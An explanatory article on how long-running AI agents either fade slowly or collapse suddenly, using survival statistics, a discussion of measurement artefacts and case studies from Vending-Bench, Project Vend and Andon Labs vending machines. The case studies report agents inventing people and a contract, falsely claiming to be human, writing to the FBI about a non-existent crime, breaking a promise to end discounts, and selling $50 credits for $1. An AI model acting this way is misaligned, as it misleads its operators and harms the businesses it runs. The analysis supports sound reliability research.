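# Gradual degradation and abrupt collapse in long-running AI agents

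## What are gradual degradation and abrupt collapse in a long-running agent?

Gradual degradation and abrupt collapse are two ways an AI agent can get worse at its work over a long period. In gradual degradation, the work gets slowly worse. For example, a shop run by an agent may earn a little less each week, or fill orders at prices that went out of date a month ago. In abrupt collapse, the agent works normally and then, within a short time, stops producing anything useful. The difference matters most when an agent runs for weeks or thousands of steps and nobody reads each step.

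Most of the vocabulary comes from reliability engineering and survival analysis, the branches of statistics that study how long machines work and patients live. Both fields are new to studying agents, and some terms need care when applied to them.

### The agent and its memory

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the program can run for the model, such as sending an email, checking stock or changing a price. In each turn of the loop, called a step, the program gives the model the task and the record so far, the model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record. An agent that runs a shop and takes twenty steps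 a day will take two thousand steps in a hundred days.

A long-running agent's record usually grows too long for the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic reports that even below this limit, models recall details less accurately as the window fills, though the decline appears more gradual than abrupt. Long-running agents therefore work from a shortened record. One method is compaction, in which the model summarises the record and the agent continues from the summary. Another is to have the agent write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent running a simulated vending machine received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had a scratchpad and two databases for everything else.

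So what an agent does on day 80 depends on summaries and notes from the previous 79 days, and it can no longer see anything they leave out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible decisions about what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need. The system it describes keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, which the agent can consult. Such a log is also useful to the operator.

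### Runs, output and failure

A run is one continuous operation of an agent, from its start until it finishes, fails or is stopped. For example, if an operator starts 100 copies of the same shop agent and lets each trade for up to 100 days, that makes 100 runs. A run's output path is some measure of the agent's useful work over time. In this example the measure is daily profit, and one run's path might begin $20, $19, $21.

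The failure time is when a run first meets a stated failure condition. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the choice of condition to the engineer and the customer. If the operator of the shops counts seven days in a row without profit as failure, a run that first completes such a streak on day 46 has a failure time of 46.

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If 80 of the 100 runs are still going at the start of day 40 and 4 of them fail that day, the hazard for day 40 is 4/80, or 5%. The 20 runs that failed earlier no longer count. The survival function is the probability that a run has not failed by a given time. After day 40, 76 of the 100 runs remain, so its estimated value there is 0.76. With a separate hazard *h* for each day, the two quantities fit together as

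S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

Under this formula, only about 37% of runs would survive 100 days at a constant hazard of 1% a day.

A censored run is one that ended before anyone saw a failure. If 30 shops are still trading when the operator closes the trial on day 100, the operator knows only that they didn't fail in the first 100 days. Dropping these runs would make the agent look worse than it is, because they lasted longest.

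Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these terms to 84,540 real agent runs. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could wait for a larger reward or claim a smaller one. A claim ended the run and counted as a failure. Failures made up 17.6% of runs, and the other 82.4% reached the last step and entered the analysis as censored. The hazard was much higher at the outset, when about 6.2% of agents claimed, than at later steps, where it works out to an average of roughly 0.7% per step.

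The models in that experiment are mostly small or old, and waiting for a reward is very different from running a shop, so the rates should not be applied to other models and tasks. The data also have a recurring limitation in agent research: they show when agents failed but not how their output changed over time. An agent that is waiting performs neither well nor badly, so these records cannot show whether its performance declined before it claimed the reward.

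### Two patterns, defined by the interval between checks

Gradual degradation is a decline in an agent's output over many of the operator's checks. Abrupt collapse is a drop from normal output to failure between two consecutive checks. If the agent's behaviour also becomes incoherent, the collapse is called a meltdown.

Both definitions compare the length of the fall with how often the operator checks, so the same behavior by an agent can fit either one. Suppose sales at a shop run by an agent slide from their usual level to nothing over three days. An operator who checks hourly gets 72 readings during the slide and sees a gradual degradation. An operator who checks monthly most likely sees normal sales at one check and none at the next, which is an abrupt collapse. (The monthly check has about a 3 in 30 chance of landing inside the slide, which would give a single reading partway down.)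 Daily checks would give about three readings, and neither label fits well. In that case it is better to report the length of the fall and the interval between checks, without a label.

The relative definition shows whether the operator will get a reading between normal output and failure, while there is still time to act. An absolute boundary, such as calling any fall of less than a day abrupt, would not show this, though it would make agents easier to compare. Under the relative definition, the claim that an agent "collapses abruptly" is incomplete unless it includes how often the operator checked.

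Reliability engineers have long worked with records of this kind. NIST uses the term readout or interval data when the engineer knows only that a unit failed between two inspections. Agents have an advantage over most machines because, if the program keeps a full log, the operator can later reconstruct how the output changed day by day or step by step. What looked like an abrupt collapse at monthly checks may turn out to have been a three-day decline. This helps with diagnosis but comes too late to save the run. A fall that happens within a single step, for instance when the program can no longer read the model's tool requests, is abrupt however often the operator checks.

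### One shop agent, four histories

The following histories are invented. In each, the same shop agent starts out earning $20 a day and trades for 100 days.

In the slow fade, daily profit falls by 15 cents a day and ends at $5. In the sudden stop, profit is $20 a day through day 70 and zero after that. In the fade with a stop, profit falls by the same 15 cents a day to $11.15 on day 59, then is zero from day 60 on. In the lapse, profit is zero from day 40 to day 44 and $20 on every other day.

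The table gives daily profit at a check every 25 days, then the failure time under two different conditions.

| History | Day 0 | Day 25 | Day 50 | Day 75 | Day 100 | Failure = profit of $10 or less | Failure = seven zero days in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fade | $20 | $16.25 | $12.50 | $8.75 | $5 | day 67 | none (censored) |
| Sudden stop | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 | day 71 | day 77 |
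| Fade with a stop | $20 | $16.25 | $12.50 | $0 | $0 | day 60 | day 66 |
| Lapse | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | day 40 | none (censored) |

The slow fade is gradual degradation on this schedule, and more clearly so on a weekly one, where each of 14 checks would come in about a dollar below the last. Whether the agent failed at all depends on how failure is defined. An operator who counts a failure only after seven dead days will record a run that lasted to the end, even though the shop has lost three quarters of its daily profit.

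The sudden stop is abrupt collapse whether the operator checks weekly or every 25 days. From the readings up to day 70, the operator could not tell this shop from one that will keep trading for another year. *Vending-Bench* reports a broadly similar real run, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.

The fade with a stop contains both patterns and is the hardest of the four to interpret. The decline may have made the stop more likely, for example if stale notes led to a bad order that left the agent stuck. Or the stop might have come on day 60 even without the decline. An operator can't tell which from one run, and would need to check across many runs whether the shops with lower profit stop more often than the others.

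The 25-day checks miss the lapse. Weekly checks would show it once, on day 42, and show a normal shop again on day 49. Under the $10 condition the run failed on day 40, because the failure time is when the condition is first met, even if the agent later recovers. Under the seven-day condition it never failed. Recovery also complicates the statistics. NIST restricts the hazard to the first failures of units that are not repaired, and for systems that fail and return to service it counts how often failures recur. It also notes that some units appear to "heal themselves", which makes their decline difficult to model. Agents occasionally do this too. Backlund and Petersson describe a run with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that went off course and later resumed selling. An operator who expects lapses should decide beforehand how long one may last before it counts as a failure.

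### Soft and hard failure

Reliability engineers draw a related distinction about what makes a failure a failure. A soft failure occurs when a declining quantity crosses a set limit. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, give the example of a car tyre: the tread wears down, and below a certain depth the tyre is no longer safe, although it still rolls. If D(t) is the accumulated degradation at time t and D₀ is the limit, the failure time is

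T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀},

the first moment at which degradation reaches the limit. For the slow fade, D(t) is the daily profit lost since the start, 0.15t dollars. A floor of $10 a day means D₀ = 10 and puts the failure on day 67. Raising the floor to $15 moves it to day 34, and lowering it to $8 moves it to day 80. The agent's decline is identical each time. Clark and colleagues stress this sensitivity: different limits applied to the same paths can produce very different distributions of failure times. Anyone who reports that an agent "lasts 67 days" owes the reader the limit as well.

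A hard failure, such as the sudden stop, comes from a sudden event, whatever the level of output before it. There is no limit to set, so engineers describe the risk with a hazard, as Yang, Weller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling*. Soft and hard failures often influence each other. In the hydraulic actuators that Yang and colleagues mention, wear sheds debris, which makes an abrupt jam more likely. Conversely, in the model in *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019), a large enough shock destroys a component, while a smaller one adds to its wear and brings the soft failure closer. One confusing email could plausibly affect an agent in either way, by halting it immediately or by leaving a wrong price in its notes that costs a little profit every day afterwards.

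Soft failure often coincides with gradual degradation, and hard failure with abrupt collapse, but the terms describe different things. Soft and hard refer to the cause of a failure and the rule that defines it, while gradual and abrupt refer to how fast the decline is relative to the time between checks. For example, a shop that slides below its $10 floor in three days has failed softly, but an owner who checks once a month sees an abrupt collapse. A slow decline with no set limit is gradual degradation without a failure time.

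### Why the operator should care

With weekly checks, the sudden stop costs at most seven days of profit, $140, before someone notices. The slow fade costs about $750 over the 100 days compared with a steady shop, and it would never trigger an alarm set to go off at zero profit. To catch the slow fade, the operator needs a trend line and a minimum acceptable profit. A trend line is useless for the sudden stop, so the money is better spent on frequent automatic checks and a way to restart the agent.

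They also differ in how much an operator can learn from runs that have not failed. When output declines steadily, every reading helps predict when it will reach the limit, and NIST points out that engineers can then estimate failure times without waiting for failures. When runs stop suddenly, the information comes mostly from the failures themselves. NIST considers a test in which 5 of 10 units fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. An operator with three shops that have each run for a month at a steady $20 therefore knows rather little about the risk of a sudden stop.

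All this assumes that the operator is measuring the right thing. A shop agent that has stopped reordering can keep earning $20 a day until the shelves are empty, so a problem that began weeks earlier looks like a sudden stop in the profit figures. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a similar problem with memory, in which a production agent behaves reliably for weeks and then silently regresses after its memory is compacted again. It also mentions coding agents that compress months of a project into a fixed-size summary and lose rarely used details such as configuration values. An operator who tracks only finished work may not notice that loss until a task needs the missing value.

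## How can averages and scores make one pattern look like the other?

Even an operator who measures the right thing can mistake one pattern for the other when summarising the numbers. Averaging many runs can make sudden stops look like a smooth decline. A smooth decline can also look like a sudden failure if the operator scores it against a pass mark.

### A decline that no agent went through

Suppose 100 shop agents each earn $20 a day, and each has a 1% chance per day of stopping for good. On average, 61 will still be running after day 50 and 37 after day 100. If stopped agents count as zero, mean income is about $12.10 on day 50 and $7.30 on day 100. On a chart this looks like gradual degradation, even though each agent earned a steady $20 a day until it stopped.

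The curve is also close to that of the slow fade described earlier, in which earnings are $12.50 on day 50 and $8.75 on day 75. The mean of the 100 stopping shops on day 75 is $9.40. An operator who saw only the mean could easily set up trend monitoring when the shops needed automatic restarts.

The mean has two parts:

mean output of all runs = share of runs still going × mean output of the runs still going.

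The mean falls if fewer shops are still running or if the average among the running shops drops. Here the running shops stay at $20, so the curve is the fraction of shops still running at each point (the survival function) multiplied by $20.

Error bands don't help much. On day 100 the standard deviation across the shops is about $9.60, so a band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from −$2.30 to about $17. That range includes losses, which no shop is making, and excludes the $20 that 37 shops are earning. A histogram for that day would show the two groups.

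The mean doesn't describe any one agent, but it is a good forecast for someone who owns all 100 shops, because their total income will decline smoothly.

### The dispute over group learning curves

Psychologists studying learning have also asked whether a smooth rise in a group's scores means that each member improves smoothly. *Slow or sudden*, a review of the question for neuroscientists, traces the objection to averaging back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky held that only the study of individual animals gives valid information about behaviour. In 1956 William Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. Glautier (2013) explains in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* that the mean of several curves is generally not the curve of the mean individual. For example, if one agent stops on day 40 and another on day 80, their mean output falls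 in two steps, while the output of an agent that stopped on day 60, the mean failure time, would fall in one.

In 2004, Gallistel and colleagues examined the records of individual animals in several standard conditioning experiments. They found that most animals improved abruptly and concluded that averaging had produced the gradual group curve.

Later studies of people had more mixed results. When Glautier's participants learned to predict outcomes from cues, some found the solution at once, some approached it slowly, and some gave answers that kept fluctuating. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each. Several smooth pieces joined together fitted these curves better than one smooth curve did, and performance usually dipped briefly at the joins. So a smooth average doesn't prove either that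 the individual paths are smooth or that they contain jumps.

### Lining up the runs on their failures

Hayes proposed a remedy in 1953, the backward learning curve. The researcher picks a criterion of success, finds the point at which each learner met it, and averages the learners' scores counting back from that point.

In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulate 50 learners who each jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. Their average accuracy rises slowly over the whole session. When Smith and Ell instead align the learners at the moment each began a long run of at least 83% correct, the average shows the jump.

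For agents, the operator can label the day each run fails as day 0, then average output across runs on day −1, day −2 and so on. For the 100 shops that stop abruptly, the average would stay at $20 through day −1 and drop to zero on day 0. For a group of shops that fade and count as failed at $10, the average would decline gradually to $10.

However, the choice of criterion can exaggerate the jump. Smith and Ell point out that scores just before a learner meets the criterion are biased low, because a high score there would have meant meeting it earlier. They simulated learners of known ability to measure this bias and found almost none in data from human volunteers, whose accuracy really had jumped from about 55% to 96%.

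The bias could be much worse for a shop. If failure means seven straight days without profit, and the operator lines the runs up on the first of those days, the day before must have been profitable, or the streak would have begun sooner. The average will therefore drop to zero at that point even if sales had already dwindled to one a week. Looking at the whole month before failure helps, as does running simulated shops with a known slow decline through the same procedure.

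A backward average leaves out censored runs because they have no failure time. The operator can compare each failed run with the runs still running on the same calendar day to learn whether its output dropped more before failure than it would have anyway.

### Averages over the survivors

Averaging only the runs that are still going causes the opposite error. Suppose 100 shops start at $20 a day and decline steadily. The best loses 0.4 cents a day, the next 0.8 cents, and so on up to 40 cents for the worst. The operator closes any shop that falls below $10.

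| Day | Shops still open | Mean of open shops | Mean of all 100, closed shops as $0 | Mean of the 25 shops that last to day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 25 | 100 | $14.95 | $14.95 | $18.70 |
| 50 | 50 | $14.90 | $7.45 | $17.40 |
| 75 | 33 | $14.90 | $4.92 | $16.10 |
| 100 | 25 | $14.80 | $3.70 | $14.80 |

From day 25 on, every open shop keeps declining, but the mean of the open shops hardly moves because the worst ones close and drop out of it. This makes it look as if the agents got a little worse at first and then stopped declining.

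The same bias appears in education research. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that pupils' accuracy in practising a musical pitch rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 72.7% on the thirtieth. Fewer pupils made the later attempts, so some of the gain may reflect which pupils kept practising. The researchers therefore recalculated the curve using only sequences of at least thirty attempts, 11.8% of the total.

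Using this fixed group removes the false plateau, as the last column of the table shows, but it introduces another bias because the group contains only the shops that held up best. Those 25 lose about 5 cents a day on average, while the full 100 initially lose about 20. An operator who wants to know how fast a new shop will decline also needs the early readings from the shops that later closed.

### Totals and rates

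Even in a single run, the choice of measure can make an abrupt collapse look gradual. Backlund and Petersson's simulated business starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine. If sales stopped in one day with $500 in hand and the agent bought nothing more, a chart of the cash balance would show a slow decline lasting 250 days. Bankruptcy would come later still, because the rules end a run only after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees.

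A cash balance is a running total, so it can change slowly even when sales stop abruptly. Daily sales would show the stop immediately. Moving averages cause a milder version of the same problem. If daily sales drop from $20 to zero, the 30-day average falls by about 67 cents a day for a month.

A total can also hide a slow decline. A shop might start with $500, make $4.90 on its first day after all costs, and make 10 cents less each day after that. Its balance would grow for seven weeks, to about $620, because daily profit wouldn't reach zero until day 50. Losses would then mount until the money ran out on day 162. Daily profit would show gradual degradation from the start, but a record of whether the shop was solvent would show 161 solvent days and then a sudden failure.

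Net worth, the main score in Backlund and Petersson's test, also counts unsold stock at its purchase price, so an agent can fill a storeroom with goods nobody wants without lowering its score. Tracking units sold per day would reveal this. Daily figures are noisy, so weekly sales may be a better measure for a small shop, although they would show a sudden stop a few days late.

### Pass marks and all-or-nothing scores

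Solvency is one example of a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. If Z is a continuous score and τ the pass mark, a pass-or-fail test reports only

A = P(Z > τ),

the probability that the score is above the mark. Z can change smoothly while A changes sharply. Take a large group of shops whose mean profit falls by 15 cents a day, with a standard deviation of $1 between shops, and set the pass mark at $10. As the mean slides from $12 to $8, the share of shops that pass drops from about 98% to 2%. That takes 27 days, and before and after it the pass rate barely moves, although profits fall at the same speed throughout.

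A test that requires many correct steps in a row also exaggerates change. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *L* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴸ. At 99.9% reliability per step, an agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. At 99%, it completes about 37%, and at 95%, fewer than 1%.

This formula was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be missing from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. Models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve abruptly at arithmetic when every digit had to be right, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more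 than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

Several replies have since shown that scoring can't explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models through training on two sets of exam questions. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain point. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer began to rise at the same point, and that measure has no pass mark. (A third measure, the Brier score, had already been improving somewhat before then.)

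Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to the substitute score. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000. The same problem arises with agents. If an agent fills in nineteen fields of an order correctly but gets the delivery address wrong, it may score 95% with partial credit even if the order never reaches the customer.

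*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the reply most relevant to agent runs because it connects the scoring problem to the averaging problem. The team trained 80 copies of a small model on the same mix of text, changing only the random starting values in the last layers. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies ended near 0% on the exam and others at 25% or above, and the two groups were still visible on a continuous measure. In related experiments on addition, the share of successful copies grew smoothly with model size, although testing only one model at each size could show a sudden jump. The 100 stopping shops follow the same pattern, since individual runs change abruptly while the proportion that have stopped changes smoothly.

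The models in this dispute differ in size or training, and none of the experiments follows one agent through a long run. But the check that Schaeffer and colleagues used, rescoring the same outputs with a graded measure, can also be applied to long runs. If a shop agent seems to fail suddenly when scored against a pass mark, its daily profit will usually show whether it was declining beforehand. Bankruptcy needs more care because running out of money changes what the agent can do, which makes it a real event even when slow losses caused it.

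### What a report of agent runs should include

Readers can tell gradual degradation from abrupt collapse only if a report shows each run's output over time. Five or ten runs can fit on one chart as thin lines. With hundreds, researchers can plot how many runs fall into each band of output on each day, and publish the data for each run. Either chart can also include a line for the mean.

The paths should show a rate, such as units sold per day, alongside any total, such as cash or net worth. If the main result depends on a pass mark, readers also need the underlying score so they can try a different mark.

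A graph of average performance over time should show the number of runs still going in a row beneath the time axis, as medical researchers commonly do with survival curves. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of a fall in their agents' average tool use to the shrinking number of runs. The report should also give the reason each run ended, since a run that hit a message limit is censored, while one that went bankrupt has failed. If both drop out of the average without comment, readers can't tell which kind of ending shaped the curve.

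## Did the first vending-machine agents fade or break down suddenly?

Vending-Bench was one of the first public tests of whether an AI agent could keep doing one simple job for months. Backlund and Petersson, of the AI safety company Andon Labs, published it in February 2025. The failures they describe in detail are mostly sudden. Some agents also slowed down or idled, though the averages make this look more common than it was. A real shop that Andon Labs and Anthropic opened that spring instead lost money slowly for about a month, and its one bizarre episode lasted about a day.

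### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for a machine with twelve slots. It has to find wholesalers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the takings. GPT-4o, another language model, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula calculates daily sales from the prices, the variety on offer, the weather, the season and the day of the week. For physical jobs such as restocking, the agent gives instructions to a second AI agent, the sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker. Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

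Runs ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent went bankrupt. Each model had five runs, most of which used about 25 million tokens. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the same job through a chat window for five hours. The table shows the two best of the nine models, two weaker ones and the person.

| Operator | Mean net worth at end | Lowest net worth | Mean items sold | Mean days until sales stop | Share of run's days before sales stop |
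|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 80.3% |
| Person (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 12.9% |

On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. The person was still selling when the session ended, so 67 days is a minimum for how long they could have continued. The averages presumably treat any agent that was still selling at the message limit the same way. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have kept selling for longer than its recorded average of 102 days.

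The averages also combine very different runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold an average of 89 items over five runs, but one run made all the sales, about 445 items, and the other four failed within a few days without selling anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest mean net worth, but only three of its five runs made money, compared with four of o3-mini's, and at least one Sonnet run sold nothing.

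### Signs of fading

The main evidence for fading is that average daily tool use fell over time for every model, and it dropped noticeably after about day 120. In this business, fewer tool calls usually mean fewer orders and less restocking. The average net worth of the o3-mini runs rose at first, then levelled off, and finally shrank because of the daily fee.

The message limit accounts for part of this. An agent limited to 2,000 messages can only get past day 120 if it has averaged fewer than 17 a day. The longest o3-mini run lasted 222 days, at about nine messages a day. Agents that use more messages per day run out sooner and drop off the chart, leaving the slower ones. The number of runs also shrinks over time, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge.

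Individual runs are better evidence. In its most profitable run, o3-mini went through periods when it only skipped to the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Across its runs, long stretches of little activity coincided with a drop in net worth around day 150. This looks more like a series of lapses than a steady decline.

A lack of financial pressure may explain some of the idling. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, its sales didn't rise, and it tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day. With a $5 fee, all five runs ended before day 100.

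The best Claude 3.5 Sonnet run shows a different kind of slow loss. The agent kept to a routine throughout, tracked how fast each product sold and noticed that weekends were busier. But when the machine ran low, it ordered more goods even though it still had stock in storage. Unsold goods piled up and tied up more and more of its cash. The mistake itself seems to have stayed the same, so the growing cost is weak evidence that the agent was getting worse. This was one of nine runs, out of ten by the two best models, that ended with $500 or less in cash.

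Newer models seem better at keeping up their pace. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test, reports that the top performers use their tools at a consistent rate throughout a simulated year.

### Sudden stops

The best-known failure is the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent's attempts to stock the machine before its goods had arrived failed. By message 190 it was searching the web for a way to contact the chief executive about a "vending machine system failure". By message 245 it had announced that the business was closing. It then noticed that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

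From then on, the program kept sending an automatic reminder to continue the mission. At message 391 the agent replied that "the business is dead", and it later wrote that the laws of physics ruled out the shop's existence. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

The agent had also misread the rules, expecting to fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. Its crime report listed a remaining balance of $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. An operator who checked only for bankruptcy would have found nothing wrong, but checking sales would have revealed a failure from the start, because the agent never managed to stock the machine. Backlund and Petersson call this a meltdown. The behaviour was certainly incoherent, but the run doesn't quite fit the term if a meltdown requires a fall from normal output.

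The worst o3-mini run failed less dramatically. After a similar mix-up over a delivery, the agent spent a while looking for someone to fix the problem. Then it began writing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, such as a promise to move on to the next day, instead of in the format the program could run. It made no working tool call in the last 1,300 or so messages, about half of which were automatic reminders. This counts as an abrupt collapse almost regardless of how often the run is checked.

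The shares in the table's last column probably overstate how much of each run was productive, because they are based on simulated days. Only tool calls move the simulated clock, so it should have stood still while these agents wrote messages without using a tool. A chart by day would show the o3-mini run ending, but not that nearly two thirds of its messages did nothing useful. Counting messages would show these unproductive periods better.

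In one Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the agent's behaviour kept getting stranger long after the business had stopped working. It had checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, and the notice it gave of legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The decline was plain in the emails, but sales alone would not have shown any difference between the early and later weeks of the dispute.

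### One misread delivery date

Most of these failures began with the same small mistake. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as delivered and told the sub-agent to restock. If the goods weren't arriving until later that day, the sub-agent reported an error. The agent then looked for an explanation and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist, while its own earlier messages repeated the false assumption.

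A person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery confirmation email or checking the stock again that evening. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded by writing that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. The second-shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new one, but the real problem was that the agent hadn't worked out how to stock the machine.

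The risk of collapse therefore probably depends more on the number of deliveries than on the number of days. Every order gives the agent another chance to make the mistake, and the first delivery comes early, which would help explain why so many runs collapsed within days. If so, a simple change, such as noting in the restocking error that the order is still in transit, might have prevented many of the collapses, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

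Recovery was possible but rare. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. By message 970 it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began writing a story about itself in the third person. Around message 1,081, while writing that story, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It told the sub-agent to try again and made some sales. The facts it needed had been in its inbox for some time. An operator who declared the run dead after, say, 500 useless messages would have been wrong, although restarting the agent would almost certainly have been cheaper than waiting.

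### Was full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents stopped working because their memory was full. An agent's visible history stopped growing once it reached the 30,000-token limit, so if growing input were the whole problem, agents should have failed before then. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the memory had filled, with a gap ranging from 2 days for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 51 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input could not be the sole explanation.

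That correlation is weak evidence. It compares averages for nine models, so it can't show whether runs of the same model failed earlier when their memory filled earlier. It also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, for which sales stopped on day 25 and memory filled on day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. The Gemini 2.0 Pro figures may come from a single run, because its mean and minimum results are identical.

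A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that memory was to blame either. An agent that sends more messages per simulated day will fill its memory in fewer days, but it will also reach the message limit in fewer days, which leaves it less time to sell. Differences in pace could therefore produce the correlation even if a full memory did no harm.

Memory could hurt an agent either because a long history confuses the model or because the agent loses a fact that has dropped out of the history. Failures after the memory has filled count against the first explanation but fit the second quite well. A separate experiment gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. That makes lost facts a less likely cause, but the experiment used one fairly weak model and five runs per setting.

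The causes of the early failures are easier to judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, 24 days before its memory filled, so it had usually lost nothing from its history by then. A single misread email is enough to cause the delivery mistake. It remains unclear why some agents sold steadily for 100 days and then stopped.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real-world trial in which the company and Andon Labs gave an agent a similar job. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

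The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. Much of the trouble came from pricing. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, by 45 cents. It also gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them and gave some items away.

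One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but resumed them within days.

Claudius's decline looks like gradual degradation on a chart of net worth because net worth is a running total, which keeps falling even if an agent prices its goods equally badly every day. Anthropic describes an agent that kept repeating its mistakes rather than one whose work got worse. The decline was also uneven, with the steepest drop coming when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which an employee's joke had made popular, and then priced them below cost.

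The strangest episode began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who didn't exist. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noted that the date was April Fools' Day, recorded a meeting with security that had never happened, and told staff that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what started the confusion or how the agent recovered.

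Claudius's breakdown was a two-day lapse. Someone checking the accounts weekly would probably have missed it, and Anthropic reports no fall in sales during those two days. In the o3-mini run, by contrast, the replies were calm and sensible, but no work got done. An operator who watches only for bizarre messages will miss that kind of failure.

People also told Claudius when it was wrong, while the simulated agents in Vending-Bench received only an automatic instruction to continue. This may be why Claudius recovered, although its own explanation was false and the corrections alarmed it at first. Because it had this help, we can't tell from the shop how long such an agent would last alone.

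### Seven machines and a happy hour

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff stepped in regularly.

The most expensive mistake came from a promotion. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000. By the agent's own count, the promotion had brought in $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. When the agent was asked whether it could afford this, it sought advice from Andon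 Labs and then cancelled orders. Humans had to approve purchases, which limited the real damage.

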